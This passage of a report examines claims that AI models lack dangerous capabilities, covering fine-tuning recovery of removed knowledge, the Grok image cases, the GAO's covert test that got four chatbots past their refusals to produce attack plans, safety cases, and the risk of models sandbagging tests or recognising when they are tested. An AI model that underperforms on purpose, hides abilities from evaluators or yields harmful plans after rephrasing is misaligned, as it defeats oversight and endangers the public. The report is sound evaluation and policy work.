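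They then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on biology papers for 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words). The filtered models were still resistant at the end of the fine-tuning, and their resistance lasted more than ten times as long as that of models protected by the best methods applied after training.

In absolute terms the attack was small, taking about 17 hours on two high-end chips, and the researchers acknowledge that anyone able to run a hundred steps could probably run thousands. They expect good training material to be harder to get than computing power, since creating the WMDP questions and documents cost more than $200,000. That is plausible for dangerous material, which few people can write and fewer would share. But nobody has measured how much of it an attacker would need, and the researchers say that a better attack would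 probably get more out of their models.

The filtered models also withstood fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text. The comparison method, circuit breaking, scrambles the model's internal signals on unwanted subjects, as RMU does. The Wikipedia fine-tuning quickly undid it, even though the training had nothing to do with biology. A customer could therefore disable such a safeguard accidentally by adapting the model to office documents.

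The filtering classifier used less than 1% of the computing power that went into training, and the whole filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 chips. But a developer who discovers a dangerous capability in a finished model would have to retrain the model from the start.

Filtering also removes useful material. According to Shilov and colleagues, the biology classifier in *Deep Ignorance* caught 98% of the harmful documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were harmful. The standard tests may not show what useful knowledge a model loses as a result.

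### What filtering does not stop

A filtered model can still use information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and gave the model the relevant abstract with each question. The filtered models did well. Circuit breaking made models bad at using the abstracts, so the two methods complement each other. But no combination of defences worked when the attacker both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract.

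The test was easy because the researchers designed the questions so that a non-expert could answer them from the abstract. They also point out that a person who has the document could read it themselves. The result is more worrying for tasks where the reader has the papers but still needs help combining or applying them, though the questions didn't test such tasks.

Filtering is also better at keeping out facts than at preventing bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues discuss earlier studies in which models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to provoke into harmful answers than models that had seen it. They suggest that precise scientific knowledge comes from a small set of documents, whereas a model needs no special facts to be abusive or to go along with a harmful request. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise finds that filtering seems to work better for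 broad fields of knowledge than for narrow behaviours. So a developer can't use evidence that filtering kept out virology to argue that it will keep out fraud or manipulation.

Even for facts, filtering can reduce a capability without eliminating it. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at Anthropic that removed information on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from pretraining data. The filtering cut the model's accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities by 33% relative to chance. If the unfiltered model had scored 30 points above guessing, the filtered one would have scored about 20 points above it.

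Filtering the training data, the usual safeguard for models of biological sequences such as genomes and proteins, may also be unreliable. The developers of Evo 2, for example, left out the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) reports that a short fine-tuning run on related viruses was enough for Evo 2 to handle a virus species it had not been trained on, so an attacker would not need data on the species of interest.

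The researchers also found that, even before fine-tuning, the model's internal signals could be used to predict the effects of mutations to some extent. Leaving out the viral genomes had not prevented this, perhaps because the model could learn the relevant patterns from other organisms. Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* adds that the predictions correlated only weakly with the measured effects, at about 0.2, which is too low for reliable misuse.

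*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) points out that nobody knows how well Evo 2 would have done without the filter, so the filter's effect is unknown. The Microsoft study lacks a similar comparison, since it reports no attacks on the reference model that was not trained on the removed authors' work.

### Finer filters and removable parts

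Much of the waste in filtering comes from removing whole documents. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual words and phrases instead. A news report on a war might contain two sentences about an infectious disease, and their method hides those sentences and keeps the rest. They tried to remove medical knowledge, as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject, while preserving knowledge of biology.

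The largest models had 1.8 billion weights. The versions trained on filtered data scored at about chance on two sets of medical exam questions. They lost a little knowledge of biology but no measurable knowledge of other subjects. Filtering words and phrases harmed knowledge of biology less than filtering whole documents did, for the same reduction in medical knowledge.

The main result is a "7,000-fold compute slowdown", meaning that the filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. For document filtering, the factor was about 30. The computing power used to train the study's ordinary models varied by a factor of roughly 100, so the 7,000 figure seems to depend on extending their trend well below the smallest model. The figure describes how well a model predicts text, not how much harder an attacker would have to work.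 In the fine-tuning test, the filtered model needed about 13 times as much medical text as an RMU-treated one to catch up with an ordinary model.

Shilov and colleagues developed an alternative for cases where the labels are unreliable. Their method, known as knowledge localisation, reserves a small part of the model for the unwanted subject. Training on a text labelled "biology" changes only the reserved part. Texts that the labelling missed also tend to change mainly that part, because it already handles the subject. After training, the developer sets the reserved part's parameters to zero.

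In a small test with English and Spanish stories, the researchers left up to 40% of the Spanish text unlabelled. After they deleted the part of the model reserved for Spanish, the rest of the largest model performed only as well in Spanish as if it had been trained on 2% of that text or less. In the Wikipedia experiment, the method resisted fine-tuning for 350 steps, the same number as the strictest filter. The method needed about 5% to 6% more computing power to reach the same general performance.

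The developer also ends up with two versions of one model, with and without the subject. The full version could serve as the positive control in tests of the other. But the developer has to keep the full version secure, because it has the capability.

A third approach filters out text on a subject and also trains the model, at intervals, to predict such text worse. Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tested this with medical text in *DETER*. At 1 billion weights, an attacker needed more than 20 times as much medical text as with filtering alone to bring the model up to an ordinary model's level. If the result holds for larger models, it would weaken the rule that never teaching a subject is the best a developer can do.

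These experiments give conflicting evidence about larger models. Rathi and Radford found that filtering held back medical knowledge more as models grew, but that larger models also needed less fine-tuning to catch up, relative to the computing power used in their original training. Shilov and colleagues warn that larger models learn more from each example, so a small amount of harmful text that slips through the filter may matter more. With their own method, less of the unlabelled material leaked into the rest of the model in larger models, but the largest model in that comparison had only 64 million weights. A developer of a leading model can't rely on any of these trends without testing its own model.

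The table pairs some claims that these experiments would support with the tests that the same models failed. In the filtering rows, a failure means that the knowledge could be added or supplied later, not that the model already had it.

| Claim a developer might make | Test passed | Test failed |
|---|---|---|
| "SimNPO made the model forget two authors" (Gupta and colleagues) | Forget quality of 0.999 | 74.7% of adaptive attacks leaked, against 87.5% with no removal; no figure for a model never taught |
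| "The model does not reveal these places" (Proud and Fram) | Refused 159 of 159 direct questions | Yes/no questions found the answer 90.8% of the time when it was on the list, though the small model did as well alone |
| "We halved the model's Perl performance without side effects" (Proud and Fram) | Five of five single-layer edits passed the checks | Eight examples restored at least half of the loss |
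| "RMU removed biology" (Shilov and colleagues) | Predicted biology text poorly after treatment | Caught up in 50 steps, against 325 to 350 for models never taught |
| "The model never learned this biology" (O'Brien and colleagues) | Chance-level score on the harder questions; resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning | Answered well with the relevant abstract in the prompt |
| "The model never learned medicine" (Rathi and Radford) | About chance on two sets of medical exam questions | Caught up after fine-tuning, with about 13 times as much text as RMU |
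| "We left these viruses out of Evo 2" (*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*) | The genomes were absent from the training data | Short fine-tuning on related viruses extended to an unseen species |

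## Outside tests of systems already in use

Reporters and regulators who check a product on the market usually have only a user account, while researchers who test removal or filtering usually have the model's weights. With only an account, they have to test the model, its refusal training, its classifiers and the rules on who may use which feature together. If a forbidden answer gets through, they can show that the product failed, but often not which part failed.

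### What X announced about Grok

Grok is xAI's chatbot, which runs inside the social network X (formerly Twitter). Around New Year 2026, many people used it to turn photographs of real women and children into sexualised pictures. X and xAI responded with a series of restrictions, introduced on 9 January (Fortune, 2026), 14 January (Amsterdam District Court, 2026) and 20 January (PPC Land).

| Date in 2026 | Restriction announced | Where, or to whom, it applied |
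|---|---|---|
| 9 January | Only paying subscribers can generate or edit images | Users without a subscription |
| 14 January | No editing of real people into revealing clothing such as bikinis | The Grok account on X, for all users |
| 14 January | No generating of real people in bikinis, underwear or similar | The Grok account and Grok in X, in countries where such pictures are illegal |
| 20 January | Stronger safeguards against nude images, and tighter limits on sexualised clothing | Grok in X and the grok.com website; the position of the separate app was less clear |

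Grok could still do the same things after the restriction of 9 January, which changed only who could ask. Deepfake expert Henry Ajder told Fortune that the restriction wouldn't help much to identify abusers either, because people can easily give false details and use temporary payment methods.

X made its main announcement on 14 January. DW quotes it as having "implemented technological measures to prevent the Grok account from allowing" the edits. This is a claim of suppression, and it covers one account on one platform. The announcement's sentence about blocking by country, which Gujarat Samachar's *Elon Musk’s X to stop Grok AI from undressing images after backlash* (2026) also quotes, implies that Grok could still make the pictures, since X would not need to block something the tool couldn't do. But within about a day, TechSpot (2026) reported a loss of ability rather than a block, writing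 that Grok's ability to make such edits "has been removed", while noting reports that users could easily get round the restriction.

### What reporters and regulators found

The Guardian's reporters tested Grok Imagine, xAI's tool for making images and video. According to LBC, they uploaded pictures of fully clothed women and asked the tool to put them in bikinis, and it went further and made short videos of the women undressing. This refutes what most readers would have taken X's announcement to mean, though it doesn't contradict X's sentence about "the Grok account", because the reporters used the same technology through Grok Imagine instead.

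Nine reporters ran a more systematic check for Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026). In the first round, Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 prompts. In 31 of those cases, the reporters had told it that the person pictured was vulnerable or would be humiliated by the images. In a second round, it did so for 29 of 43 prompts. Malwarebytes, a security company that summarised the figures, adds that systems from OpenAI, Google and Meta refused identical prompts.

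The drop in the rate from 82% to 67% between the rounds could easily be luck, because there were so few prompts. If the prompts were independent and the two rounds equally hard, a gap at least that large would appear about one time in ten even if Grok had not changed. The refusals by the other companies' systems are more informative, because they show that a filter could recognise these requests as abusive. They don't show that those systems would have kept refusing a more persistent tester.

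Brazil's authorities went beyond testing and asked X for proof. Firstpost reports that X had told them it had deleted thousands of posts and suspended hundreds of accounts. Those figures describe how X dealt with past misuse and don't show how Grok would respond to new requests. On 11 February the data protection authority (ANPD), the federal prosecutors and the consumer agency called X's measures insufficient. According to Digital Policy Alert, they found that X had supplied no evidence, technical documentation or monitoring system to show that the measures worked, and their preliminary tests indicated that Grok was still producing sexualised images, including of children. They gave X five days to fix the problem or face legal action and fines. The ANPD had relied on complaints and on its inspectors' own repeated tests of the platform.

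Ireland's Data Protection Commission (2026) opened an inquiry on 17 February into whether X's European company had met its legal duties when Grok processed people's data to make such images.

In the Netherlands, Offlimits, a non-profit that fights online sexual abuse, asked the Amsterdam court for an urgent order against X and xAI. According to Tech Policy Press, the central question was whether the companies had made it impossible to generate the images, as they claimed, or whether reasonable doubt remained. Offlimits submitted screenshots from 9 March, three days before the hearing, as evidence that Grok could still undress people. The Brussels Times' *Court bans Grok from publishing deepfake nudes without consent* (2026) mentions a video of an undressed person, made shortly before the hearing. The court found that this evidence justified the doubt.

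xAI's lawyers had argued that nobody can give a "100% guarantee", because malicious users keep finding ways round security measures, as IO+ reports. Cyprus Mail (2026) adds their conclusion, that the company should not pay for what such users do. The premise is true of every known filter. But it sits badly beside a claim to have made the images impossible, and it would carry more weight if Grok had failed once in 100,000 requests under skilled attack. The Reuters reporters got most of their images despite stating openly that the subjects had not consented.

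The court ruled on 26 March, the same day that the European Parliament approved an EU-wide ban on services of this kind. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the order forbids the companies from generating or distributing images that undress Dutch residents without their explicit consent. It also bars X from offering Grok on its platform while people can still exploit it to make illegal content. Both companies must confirm to Offlimits in writing how they have complied. The penalty is €100,000 a day, up to €10 million.

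In the written confirmation, the same companies again claim that their system lacks a capability, but this time a false claim would cost them money and an opponent has good reason to test it. Blocking users in the Netherlands would probably not satisfy the order, because it protects residents of the country and someone abroad can upload a photograph of a woman who lives there. Offlimits's lawyer, Karlijn Han, reads the order as requiring the companies to withdraw the function everywhere.

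### The GAO's covert test of four chatbots

The Grok checks took little skill. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for the US Congress, tested what a persistent user could get from four chatbots. It ran the tests in spring 2026 without telling the chatbots' developers, and published the results on 18 November in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

The investigators used usage statistics to pick the four most popular platforms: Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini. With experts, they chose two scenarios: a home-made bomb intended to kill many people and an attack on the electricity grid intended to cause economic harm. They randomly assigned two platforms to each scenario and replaced the platforms' names with letters in the report. They ran the experiment once on each platform, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite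 safeguards* (2026).

All four platforms produced attack plans, each in under 12 hours. The GAO asked experts which parts it could safely check, checked those through research, surveillance and interviews, and judged the plans viable. *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (Mascaro, 2026) reports that the investigators also found flaws: roads in the wrong place in one case and, in another, high walls that would have hidden the targets.

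Each platform also blocked the investigators at some point, by refusing, removing information or suspending the account, but they got past this with common techniques. A tester who stopped the first time this happened would have recorded all four products as safe. An initial refusal showed only that the wording of the request had triggered a safeguard. The system might still have been able to help, and the safeguard might have failed after a few hours of rephrasing.

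Counting refusals can mislead in the same way. In FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026), the GAO's Kevin Walsh recalls discussing with one of the companies more than 300 prompts that the investigators had sent it. He says the company classified about a third of the replies as benign answers, a third as refusals and a third as redirections towards something less harmful. That leaves little or no room for harmful answers, yet the investigators came away with a plan. One explanation is that each reply looked innocent to whoever classified it, and the harm lay in the combination. If so, it is more useful to measure the whole attempt, as Kaur argued for expert campaigns, and a low rate of harmful replies per prompt is a poor guide to its outcome.

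The GAO's sample is tiny when counted in whole attempts. The 3/n rule has a counterpart for tests that always succeed. If an attack works in all of n independent attempts, the 95% lower bound on its success rate is the value of p that solves pⁿ = 0.05. With one attempt the bound is 5%, so the result for any single platform is compatible with an attack that works only one time in twenty. Pooling the four successes raises the bound to 47%, but only if all four platforms and both scenarios were equally easy. The test can't rank the platforms, since each faced a single scenario once. Anthropic, which makes Claude, objected to comparisons between them.

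A low success rate would not be very reassuring, because an attacker can try again. A single success refutes an unqualified claim that a product can't help plan an attack. If the fictional developer Corvane had signed a warranty to that effect, one verified plan would have breached it.

However, this success doesn't show whether the knowledge came from the model's training or from the web. Chatbots of this kind can search the web, so a model might produce such a plan from pages it had just read, even if its developer had filtered the subject out of the training data. GAO notes that the information was not new and that the platforms' contribution was to assemble it in hours rather than weeks or months. But GAO's summary of its method doesn't mention a group doing the same task without AI, which would have been needed to measure the time saved.

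The companies' replies show how quickly such evidence goes out of date. Google pointed out that the GAO had tested earlier models, and all four companies said that they had improved their products since. That may well be true, but it needs a new test. Repeating the old prompts would be a poor test, since a company can find them in its records and block them specifically. Anthropic did not dispute that a determined tester can extract harmful content by misrepresenting the purpose of a request, but said that it could not verify the GAO's findings. The GAO shared findings with the companies on request and sensibly withheld the prompts from the public to prevent misuse, so outsiders can't rerun the test on the current versions.

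### When the test itself is a crime

Unlike the GAO's investigators, who could keep prompting a chatbot until it complied, testers in Britain could not check without legal risk whether an image generator would produce child abuse pictures. In England and Wales, the Protection of Children Act 1978 makes it an offence to make an indecent photograph or "pseudo-photograph" (a computer-made image that looks like a photograph) of a child. Having a legitimate reason is a defence to possessing or distributing such an image, but not to making one. The exceptions for making one are narrow and mainly cover criminal investigations and court proceedings. A tester therefore risked committing the offence if the prompt worked and attempting it if the prompt failed.

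This left developers with weak evidence. A developer could ask the model once and record the refusal, which carried the least legal risk because it produced no image, but the GAO's results show that a refusal establishes little. A developer could also search the training data for abuse images and delete them. But image generators can combine things they learned separately, so one trained on images of clothed children and naked adults may still be able to produce abuse images, much as CommonCanvas could draw Mickey Mouse without training on any unlicensed pictures of him.

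On 12 November 2025 the UK government proposed an amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill that would let ministers authorise testers, who could then legally try to make a model produce child sexual abuse images. The government had in mind AI developers and child-protection bodies such as the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that finds abuse images online and gets them taken down. They could test for the capability before a model's release. The proposal also covered extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent, the kind at issue in the Grok cases. The NSPCC, a children's charity, welcomed the power but argued that developers should be required to test their models.

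The announcement alone did not protect testers. A tester can rely on the provision only if Parliament has enacted the clause and ministers have designated that tester. Anyone who receives a British test report of this kind should check that both had happened by the day of the test.

Authorisation would make it legal to test whether a model can produce illegal images. One such image would refute a developer's claim that its model can't make them, but a run of attempts that produced none would still give only an upper limit on the failure rate. No one without authorisation could lawfully repeat the test. It would therefore matter a great deal who held the authorisation, because a developer testing its own model would supply the only lawful evidence for its own claim.

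## Safety cases that rest on a missing capability

In a safety case, a developer argues from test results to the conclusion that a model is safe to release. The argument is needed because a test result doesn't settle that question by itself. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces the first formal safety cases to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965. An operator should keep its case up to date until the system goes out of service.

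A safety case consists of claims, evidence and the arguments that connect them. A claim might be "this model can't help an amateur break into a power company's network", and the evidence for it might be a test score, a log or an expert's opinion. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) mainly uses two kinds of argument. Decomposition splits a broad claim into narrower ones, such as one for each type of attack, and works only if the list is complete. Substitution replaces a claim with one that is easier to test, such as replacing "the model would fail at real hacking" with "the model fails our hacking exercises". This works only if results on the exercises are a good predictor of results in real hacking. Developers should also write down the ways their argument could fail, which the paper calls defeaters.

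Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, sort arguments that an AI system is safe into four types, and illustrate them with reasons a robber won't steal a diamond. The robber might be an infant (inability), in jail (control) or honest (trustworthiness), or the head of the security firm might vouch that the diamond is safe (deference, which for AI means relying on a credible AI adviser). Unlike control, inability doesn't depend on safeguards, so an inability argument has to hold even if all of them are removed and the model runs on an outsider's computers.

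*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) puts missing capabilities and trained refusals in the same category, "intrinsic" arguments. Its examples include a model that can't cause serious harm however people modify it and a model trained to refuse. The second model still has the capability, and a few steps of fine-tuning can remove the refusals. A reader who sees "intrinsic" in a safety case therefore needs to check which of the two the developer means.

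Clymer and colleagues rate the inability argument as practical and potentially strong, but they expect it to stop working as models improve. A system that could automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some dangerous capabilities. Developers would then have to use arguments based on control, later on trustworthiness, and eventually on deference.

### From a threat to a test score

The template of Goemans and colleagues shows how a developer could argue that a model is too weak to add unacceptable cyber risk. The top claim has two parts, one about conventional attacks and one about new kinds of attack that AI might make possible. Developers can't test for attacks that nobody has imagined, so the second part rests on monitoring and on a promise to revise the case or withdraw the model. That part is much weaker for open-weight models, because a developer can't withdraw weights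 after releasing them.

For conventional attacks, the developer begins with risk models, each of which describes an attacker, a method and a target. For example, a technically minded non-expert might look for flaws in critical infrastructure software and exploit them. The developer should cover at least the easiest attacks, because if the AI model can't help with those, it probably can't help with harder ones.

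The developer next chooses proxy tasks, which are safe exercises that require the same skills. The template uses capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player must find a string of characters hidden in a computer system. The developer also needs experiments with people to set a pass mark. If non-experts with a search engine solve few challenges and apprentices in cybersecurity solve many, the developer can set the mark at the apprentices' level. The developer then claims that a non-expert with the model's help scores below that mark.

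The developer then chooses the test conditions. In an uplift experiment, people attempt the tasks with the model's help. In an automated test, the model works as an agent, alone or with hints from a tester. Both matter, because an attacker with some skill might build an agent that does better than they could by chatting with the model.

If the model stays below the pass mark, the developer concludes that it can't provide the help described in the risk model. That step needs several further premises, and Clymer and colleagues list six in their standard form of the argument:

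- The testers have identified the ways in which someone could use the model to cause the harm.
- A model that fails the proxy tasks would also fail at the real thing.
- The model fails them even after fine-tuning.
- Fine-tuning reliably brings out what the model can do.
- The model will stay unable for as long as it is in use, even if it learns or people modify it.
- The testers are about as good as real attackers at finding a way.

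Goemans and colleagues treat each claim as simply true or false, and leave probabilities for later work. Probabilities matter because small doubts about the premises add up. If a reader is 95% sure of each of the six premises, and the doubts are independent, the reader can be only about 74% sure that all six hold (0.95⁶). To be 95% sure of all six, the reader would need to be more than 99% sure of each. If any premise is false, the developer hasn't shown that the model is safe, though it may still be.

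The argument can also fail before any testing starts, if the harm doesn't require the missing capability. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) raises this objection to an argument about scheming, in which an AI secretly pursues its own goals. The argument assumed that scheming can't cause harm unless the AI has stealth and an awareness of its own situation, but didn't prove that every route to harm requires them. A fuller version of the case fixed this by examining each route and adding controls. The invented developer Corvane could make the same mistake, since a model that knows nothing about growing virus V might still help someone order equipment without attracting attention.

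### Whether the testers tried hard enough

Elicitation, which means getting a model to show what it can do, is the weakest part of the argument. A low score may mean that the model can't do the task, that the testers failed to bring out its full ability, or that the model deliberately underperformed, which researchers call sandbagging.

How hard testers should try to draw out a capability depends on the attacker in the risk model. Against an amateur, ordinary prompting may be enough. Against a well-funded group, Goemans and colleagues want testers to give the model tools such as a web browser, build software that helps it work through long tasks, and fine-tune it, until further effort brings little improvement. Even then, a government may be able to train the model on a private collection of software flaws that no tester can match.

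Clymer and colleagues consider supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on examples worked by people, the best check for hidden ability. Reinforcement learning rewards the model when it succeeds, so it can only strengthen what the model happens to try. Its failure to bring out an ability is therefore weaker evidence that the model lacks it.

OpenAI made one of the most thorough attempts to test for a missing capability in 2025, before it released the weights of its model gpt-oss. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) describes how researchers attacked the larger of the model's two versions as a skilled adversary might. The researchers assumed an attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing and collect specialist data, but couldn't train such a model from scratch.

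They first used reinforcement learning to reward gpt-oss for complying with harmful requests. Refusals fell to almost zero, and the model kept its general ability. For biology, they then trained it to use a web browser and to answer questions from specialist datasets, including WMDP. They also used another model, o3, to insert errors into published laboratory protocols, and trained gpt-oss to find the errors. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges and kept the professional-level ones for the final test.

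The released model's score on one biology test would have been misleading. gpt-oss as released scored zero on long written questions about creating biological threats because it refused to answer. After the attack, it scored above the experts' baseline of about 20%. Even after the attack, it fell short of the experts at finding errors in protocols.

The cybersecurity training had little effect. Scores on the professional challenges rose slightly, within the margin of error. In simulated networks, where the model had to chain several steps, every model in the comparison scored zero without hints. The team estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75% of them. An attacker searching public code for flaws might be able to make that many attempts, but one trying to stay unnoticed on a live system probably couldn't.

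OpenAI based its inference on a comparison with o3, which it had already rated below "High", the level at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. Since the attacked gpt-oss did worse than o3 overall, it should also be below that level. This is persuasive in cybersecurity, but in biology the margin was thin. The attacked model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests, and roughly matched it on average in outside tests with SecureBio, a non-profit. OpenAI was already treating another product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology. A modestly better attack might have mattered, and Wallace and colleagues admit they may have missed one. Their datasets were small and their tools simple, and they didn't try putting back the documents OpenAI had filtered out of the training data.

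OpenAI also argued that the release would add little to what people could already do with DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, all of which have open weights. This argument about marginal risk doesn't depend on the model lacking a capability. Wallace and colleagues themselves warn that a series of developers could each make it truthfully while open models as a group became dangerous.

By 2026 testers had a different problem because leading models passed their hardest tests. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, ran Anthropic's Mythos 5 on 38 of its most difficult software tasks, hoping to find the model's limits quickly. The model solved some tasks that no public model evaluated by METR had solved, and METR could not set an upper bound on its abilities. METR still judged it probably unable to fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. The direct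 evidence was that the model misread subtle instructions and made poor choices in an open-ended research task. The rest of the evidence came from the trend across earlier models and a small amount of information from Anthropic. That forecast is reasonable, but it differs from the inference in the template, which starts from a model that failed.

### Whether the model recognised the test

In 2024, Goemans and colleagues thought it very unlikely that leading models could sandbag (deliberately underperform on tests). Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) treated hidden ability as a serious question. Its argument about misaligned models, meaning models with goals their developer didn't intend, begins with the claim that they are "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities". Among the limitations, Anthropic lists that models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, and that "evaluation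 awareness", a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, may also be more common than it believes.

These admissions don't show that any model failed a capability test on purpose. Recognising a test is a bigger problem for tests of behaviour than for tests of ability. A model can look well behaved just by behaving well while it is being watched, but to look weak it has to fail convincingly across many tasks, and at about the level testers expect from a model of its size.

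Fine-tuning offers some protection against a model that underperforms on purpose, because training on correct solutions pushes the model to produce them. Goemans and colleagues argue that a model couldn't evade this training without a sudden jump in ability, which testers could look for by comparing it with earlier models in the same family. But fine-tuning can miss an ability if the worked examples don't suit the way the model solves the task, and Clymer and colleagues add that a sufficiently advanced model might learn to resist the training. A developer who relies on low scores should therefore publish the results from both before and after fine-tuning.

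### Low risk because of low ability

METR's reviews of Anthropic show how much can depend on the inability argument in practice. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low, as Anthropic claimed. But they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. The review, published in October, was fairly light and relied only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but did neither.

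The risk was called low because the model's capabilities were limited. If the next model is much more capable, that reason disappears even if the model behaves no worse. Anthropic would then need to support the conclusion with its safeguards and alignment evidence, which Jurkovic and colleagues found inadequate.

The margin already seemed to be shrinking. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published about two weeks later, the reviewers had much more access to the company's private data. They agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. Later in November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities relevant to AI research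 were also getting harder to measure.

Clymer and colleagues recommend testing the model on easier versions of the dangerous task to show a margin of safety. If it fails even those, better prompts or tools are unlikely to make it dangerous soon. If it passes them and fails only the full task, the developer should have the evidence for a control argument ready.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, doubts that formal verification of safety claims is the right priority yet. Cotra writes that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague for anyone to confirm or refute, and that outsiders should focus on producing and publishing evidence. Goemans and colleagues think that even an imperfect safety case helps, because it shows where people disagree. Cotra's objection is stronger against broad claims about what an AI might one day attempt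 than against claims a tester can check, such as that a specified attack on a specified file won't restore a specified skill.

### Whether removal can replace natural weakness

A developer whose model is no longer weak probably can't restore the inability argument by removing the dangerous subject from the model's knowledge. Clymer and colleagues list this technique, called unlearning, among their examples of control arguments, and the gpt-oss experiments suggest why that classification is right. Most of the model's failures in cybersecurity were general: it managed its time badly, misused its tools and gave up on promising approaches, and training on hacking didn't fix these problems. A strong model with one subject removed doesn't have these weaknesses. It can still plan, read and learn, so an attacker only has to supply the missing knowledge.

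Proud and Fram conclude that a safety case for an open-weight model can't yet rest solely on removing a capability after training. They add that no change to the weights can make recovering the capability impossible, because an attacker with enough computing power could train a new model from scratch. The practical aim is to make recovery as difficult as possible. They also think there is still time to find better methods, because in their view open-weight models haven't yet reached the level at which removal becomes critical.

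Developers have more reason to include training-data filtering in a safety case, since filtered models resisted fine-tuning for much longer in experiments by O'Brien and colleagues. Filtering also works well with other safeguards. In a hosted product, a classifier can block most requests about virus V, and a model that wasn't trained on the subject can reveal less when a request gets through. But a developer has to show how much the filtering achieved, because a regulator can tell very little about what a model can do from the fact that its data was filtered. OpenAI removed some hazardous material from the training data of gpt-oss and cut several biology datasets by about half. The model still did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, whose biology data OpenAI had not cut in this way.

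Supporters of removal can reply that a safety case only has to cover the attackers named in it. Removal is enough if those attackers can't afford to restore the capability. It is also enough if restoring it costs at least as much as the cheapest other way to get the same help, such as using another company's model, because attackers then gain nothing by choosing this one. If restoring Corvane-7's knowledge of virus V cost $200,000, removal would stop an amateur with $20,000, but not the attacker OpenAI imagined.

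The reply is sound for a model that stays on the developer's servers, where each attacker has to repeat the work and the developer may notice. It is much weaker for open weights, because one person with $200,000 can restore the knowledge and post the result, which reduces R to the cost of a download. Wallace and colleagues note that "uncensored" versions of many open models are already public. People who share a chatbot that swears might hesitate to share one that explains how to grow a virus, but a developer who relies on their restraint has to defend that assumption. Otherwise, the developer has to set B to the budget of the richest person willing to publish the restored model, even if the attacker in the risk model has far less money.

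Suppose Corvane wants to release its weights and claims that this "will not enable anyone with a biology degree and $50,000 to grow virus V before 2029". The table lists what Corvane would have to show.

| Claim | Evidence needed | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Every way of growing V with the model's help needs the removed knowledge | A list of routes by virologists, with the step in each that needs it | A route that needs only general laboratory advice |
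| The released file lacks the knowledge | Tests of that exact file in several formats and languages, alongside a reference model that never saw the material | A score clearly above the reference model's in any format |
| Restoring it costs more than $50,000 | Recovery tests by outside experts with that budget | One success within the budget |
| The file relearns the subject no faster than the reference model | The same fine-tuning for both, with the steps counted | The file catches up sooner |
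| Papers and web search don't make up for the loss | Tests with the papers in the prompt and a browser switched on | Useful help that the attacker couldn't have got by reading the papers |
| Nobody with more money will publish a restored copy | An account of who could, and why they wouldn't | A restored copy online |
| All of this will hold until 2029 | A forecast of how cheap attacks will become, with a wide margin | A new method that brings the cost below $50,000 |

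Published evidence suggests that removing knowledge from a model after training would usually fail, because the knowledge is too easy to restore or the model relearns it too quickly. Filtering it out of the training data would work better on both counts, but would offer weaker protection once an attacker gave the model the relevant papers.

Recovery tests also need a positive control. Proud and Fram didn't run recovery attacks on one of their methods, because the attacks had restored less than half of what a standard method had removed. Another failure would have been uninformative.

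Corvane would also be assessing its own work. Clymer and colleagues recommend that regulators pay independent experts to write an opposing "risk case", then hear both sides much as a court would. The experts would need the weights, the reference model and a budget at least as large as the attacker's. They would need these before the release, because Corvane can't recall the weights afterwards.

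## How the EU AI Act treats claims that a model lacks a capability

In the EU, a developer's safety argument usually goes to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models. Under the AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, a provider (a company that puts a model or system on the EU market) has more or fewer duties depending on what its product can do. A claim that a model lacks a capability can therefore have legal effect at several points, although the Act has no procedure for certifying such a claim.

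| Rule | What the provider claims | Who judges the claim | What the provider gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of a general-purpose model | The model can do only a narrow set of tasks | The provider, then the Commission if it disagrees | The rules for general-purpose models don't apply |
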